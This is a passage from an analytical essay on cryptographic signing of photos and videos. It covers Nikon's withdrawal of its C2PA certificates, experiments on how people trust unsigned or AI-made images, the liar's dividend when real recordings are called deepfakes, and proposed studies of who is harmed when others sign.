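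### When Nikon withdrew its certificates

Signatures can also fail for reasons outside the photographer's control. Nikon (2025) added a signing service to its Z6III camera on August 27, 2025. Photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw that let the camera give valid signatures to pictures that should not have received them. Nikon confirmed the problem on September 4 and suspended the service, according to a company email to customers reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued (Digital Camera World, *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*).

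Photographers who had signed honestly lost their proof of authenticity, as did any forgers. If a viewer's software displays a revoked certificate as invalid, their pictures may now look less trustworthy than unsigned ones. Kherraz's proposal to give each camera its own keys would not have helped them, because every camera of that model had the faulty feature.

Nikon's response seems justified even if forgers had signed only a few fakes. Suppose they had signed ten, and honest photographers had signed 10,000 real pictures. A signed picture would still have been 99.9% likely to be real on average. But forgers choose the pictures for which false proof is most valuable, such as a faked atrocity, so the high average would not protect the viewers who most need to know. Once signatures become easy to forge, no picture from that camera model meets McGurk and Khachaturov's condition for informative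 proof.

Revocation also works only if the software that checks signatures looks up whether a certificate is still valid. Other companies write much of that software, so a camera maker depends on them to make a revocation effective. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) makes the same point in its title.

C2PA's certification program tests cameras, verification software and the authorities that issue certificates, which should catch some faults before release. But anyone who wants to dismiss a signed picture can cite a fault like Nikon's, even if the picture came from another company's camera.

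### Pictures without a signature

Many people already doubt real pictures that carry no proof. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Some photographs carried a credit, and some AI images carried a label. On average, the choice of picture made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But many participants thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who did were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar margin.

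Part of that gap may exist because people who already distrust an outlet are probably quicker to suspect its pictures. If the suspicion does cause the loss, signing could gain up to 10 points for an outlet whose readers wrongly suspect it. The experiment tested a credit, not a signature, and readers remembered little about where the picture came from.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of customer reviews, describes Amazon as a market where any book can come under suspicion if nobody can verify its origin. It cites research showing that readers penalize AI-written text mainly when they think they are looking at a mix of human and AI work. This matches Akerlof's account of the used-car market.

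*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants ranked five descriptions of who had written a text. They most preferred "human" and "human with AI assistance", and they overwhelmingly ranked text with no stated source last. Participants were also more easily misled by flawed reasoning under the labels they liked, so a "human-made" mark may make people less critical. The ranking measures stated preferences among options seen side by side, whereas people see one post at a time in a feed and can easily overlook a missing source.

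None of these studies tested how people treat an unsigned picture when others around it are signed. Feng and colleagues couldn't test this because every post in their second round had a record. The closest evidence is an experiment on headlines by Pennycook and colleagues, in which "TRUE" stamps on some headlines made people less willing to share the unstamped ones.

### Real videos that people call fake

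Supporters of signing also hope it will protect people whose genuine recordings others dismiss as fake. When a politician escapes blame by calling a real recording fake, he benefits from what the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2021 and 2022 to test whether the tactic works. Each participant read or watched a real report of a former politician making an offensive remark. Some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. Others read an apology or a plain denial, or saw no response, depending on the experiment.

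When a story appeared as text, a politician who called it misinformation gained about 0.2 standard deviations more support than one who said nothing. In the first experiment, this response cut the share of participants who opposed him from 44% to about 33%. It also worked better than an apology. For video, it failed in three of four tests. The exception was in November 2022, when a politician who blamed his opponents for a deepfake gained 0.14 standard deviations in support.

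Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that video had lost some of its authority since the American experiments. They also note that half of the videos in those experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, which may have made them harder to deny. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, mostly German students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring through a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the clip was a deepfake. Those who read the claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

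The comparison with an apology may overstate the dividend. A politician who apologizes for being drunk at work admits it, so part of the 1.2 points reflects the damage done by confessing. The study had no group in which the politician said nothing, and most of the American tests found no dividend for video when they made that comparison. The participants were also young, unrepresentative, and judging politicians they had probably never heard of.

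A signature could remove only the part of the dividend that comes from doubt about the recording. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that the belief that the video was fake accounted for 0.2 of the 1.2 points. If that is right, a signature that removed all doubt would have left the politician with most of his advantage. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single question about the video and assumes that nothing else influenced both answers.

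No published experiment seems to have tested whether a signature defeats a false claim that a recording is fake. In the closest test, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno added a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim. The politician's gain from the claim shrank from 0.08 standard deviations to almost nothing, but the original gain was so small that it could have been chance. A fact-check also gives a conclusion about the dispute, while a signature leaves the politician free to reply that someone staged the scene or hacked the camera.

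Testing whether a signature counters a false deepfake claim would take four groups. All would watch the same genuine clip of a politician, with or without a camera's signature, and then read either nothing or the politician's claim that it is a deepfake. If the claim has an effect of 0.14 standard deviations without a signature, the study would need about 1,600 people per group to detect that a signature cancels that effect. A fifth group could read that a camera maker had once withdrawn its certificates, to measure how much a case like Nikon's makes other makers' signatures less convincing.

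### Who pays when others sign

Signing authentic content can increase trust, which gives honest people an incentive they lack when labeling AI content. In a study by Trattner and colleagues, readers trusted sources more when pictures came with details of their origin, whereas AI labels mostly lower trust or leave it unchanged. Signing therefore removes this incentive problem for people who own a device that signs and post on platforms that preserve the signature.

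Signing doesn't solve the problem for people without valid signatures, and it may make their position worse. The man who filmed the police with a seven-year-old phone loses nothing while almost nobody signs. But as signing spreads, first through default settings and then through AB 853, viewers will have more reason to doubt him. The harm from other people's fakes would then fall mainly on honest people with old phones, broken records or revoked certificates.

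Viewers may not become more suspicious of unsigned content, since most readers in the Norwegian test never noticed the icon. If viewers ignore missing signatures, signing helps only the people who sign.

Researchers could test the effect of signing with a mock social media feed in which half the pictures are real and half are AI-made. They would sign none of the real pictures for one group, and a randomly chosen tenth, half or nine tenths for the others. Participants would then judge whether each pictured event had happened. If belief in unsigned fakes falls as more real pictures are signed, signing helps expose deceivers, but if belief in unsigned real pictures falls as much, it also harms honest people who can't sign. An extra group could first read a short note saying that many phones cannot sign pictures. This would test whether WITNESS's advice not to discredit unsigned media protects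 honest people without also protecting fraudsters.

A platform could run the same test on real posts, because Pixel phones sign photos by default and their owners are therefore not just people who want to prove their honesty. Instagram could show the camera badge to a random half of its users and compare how often each half reports, shares or disputes genuine pictures from phones that don't sign.
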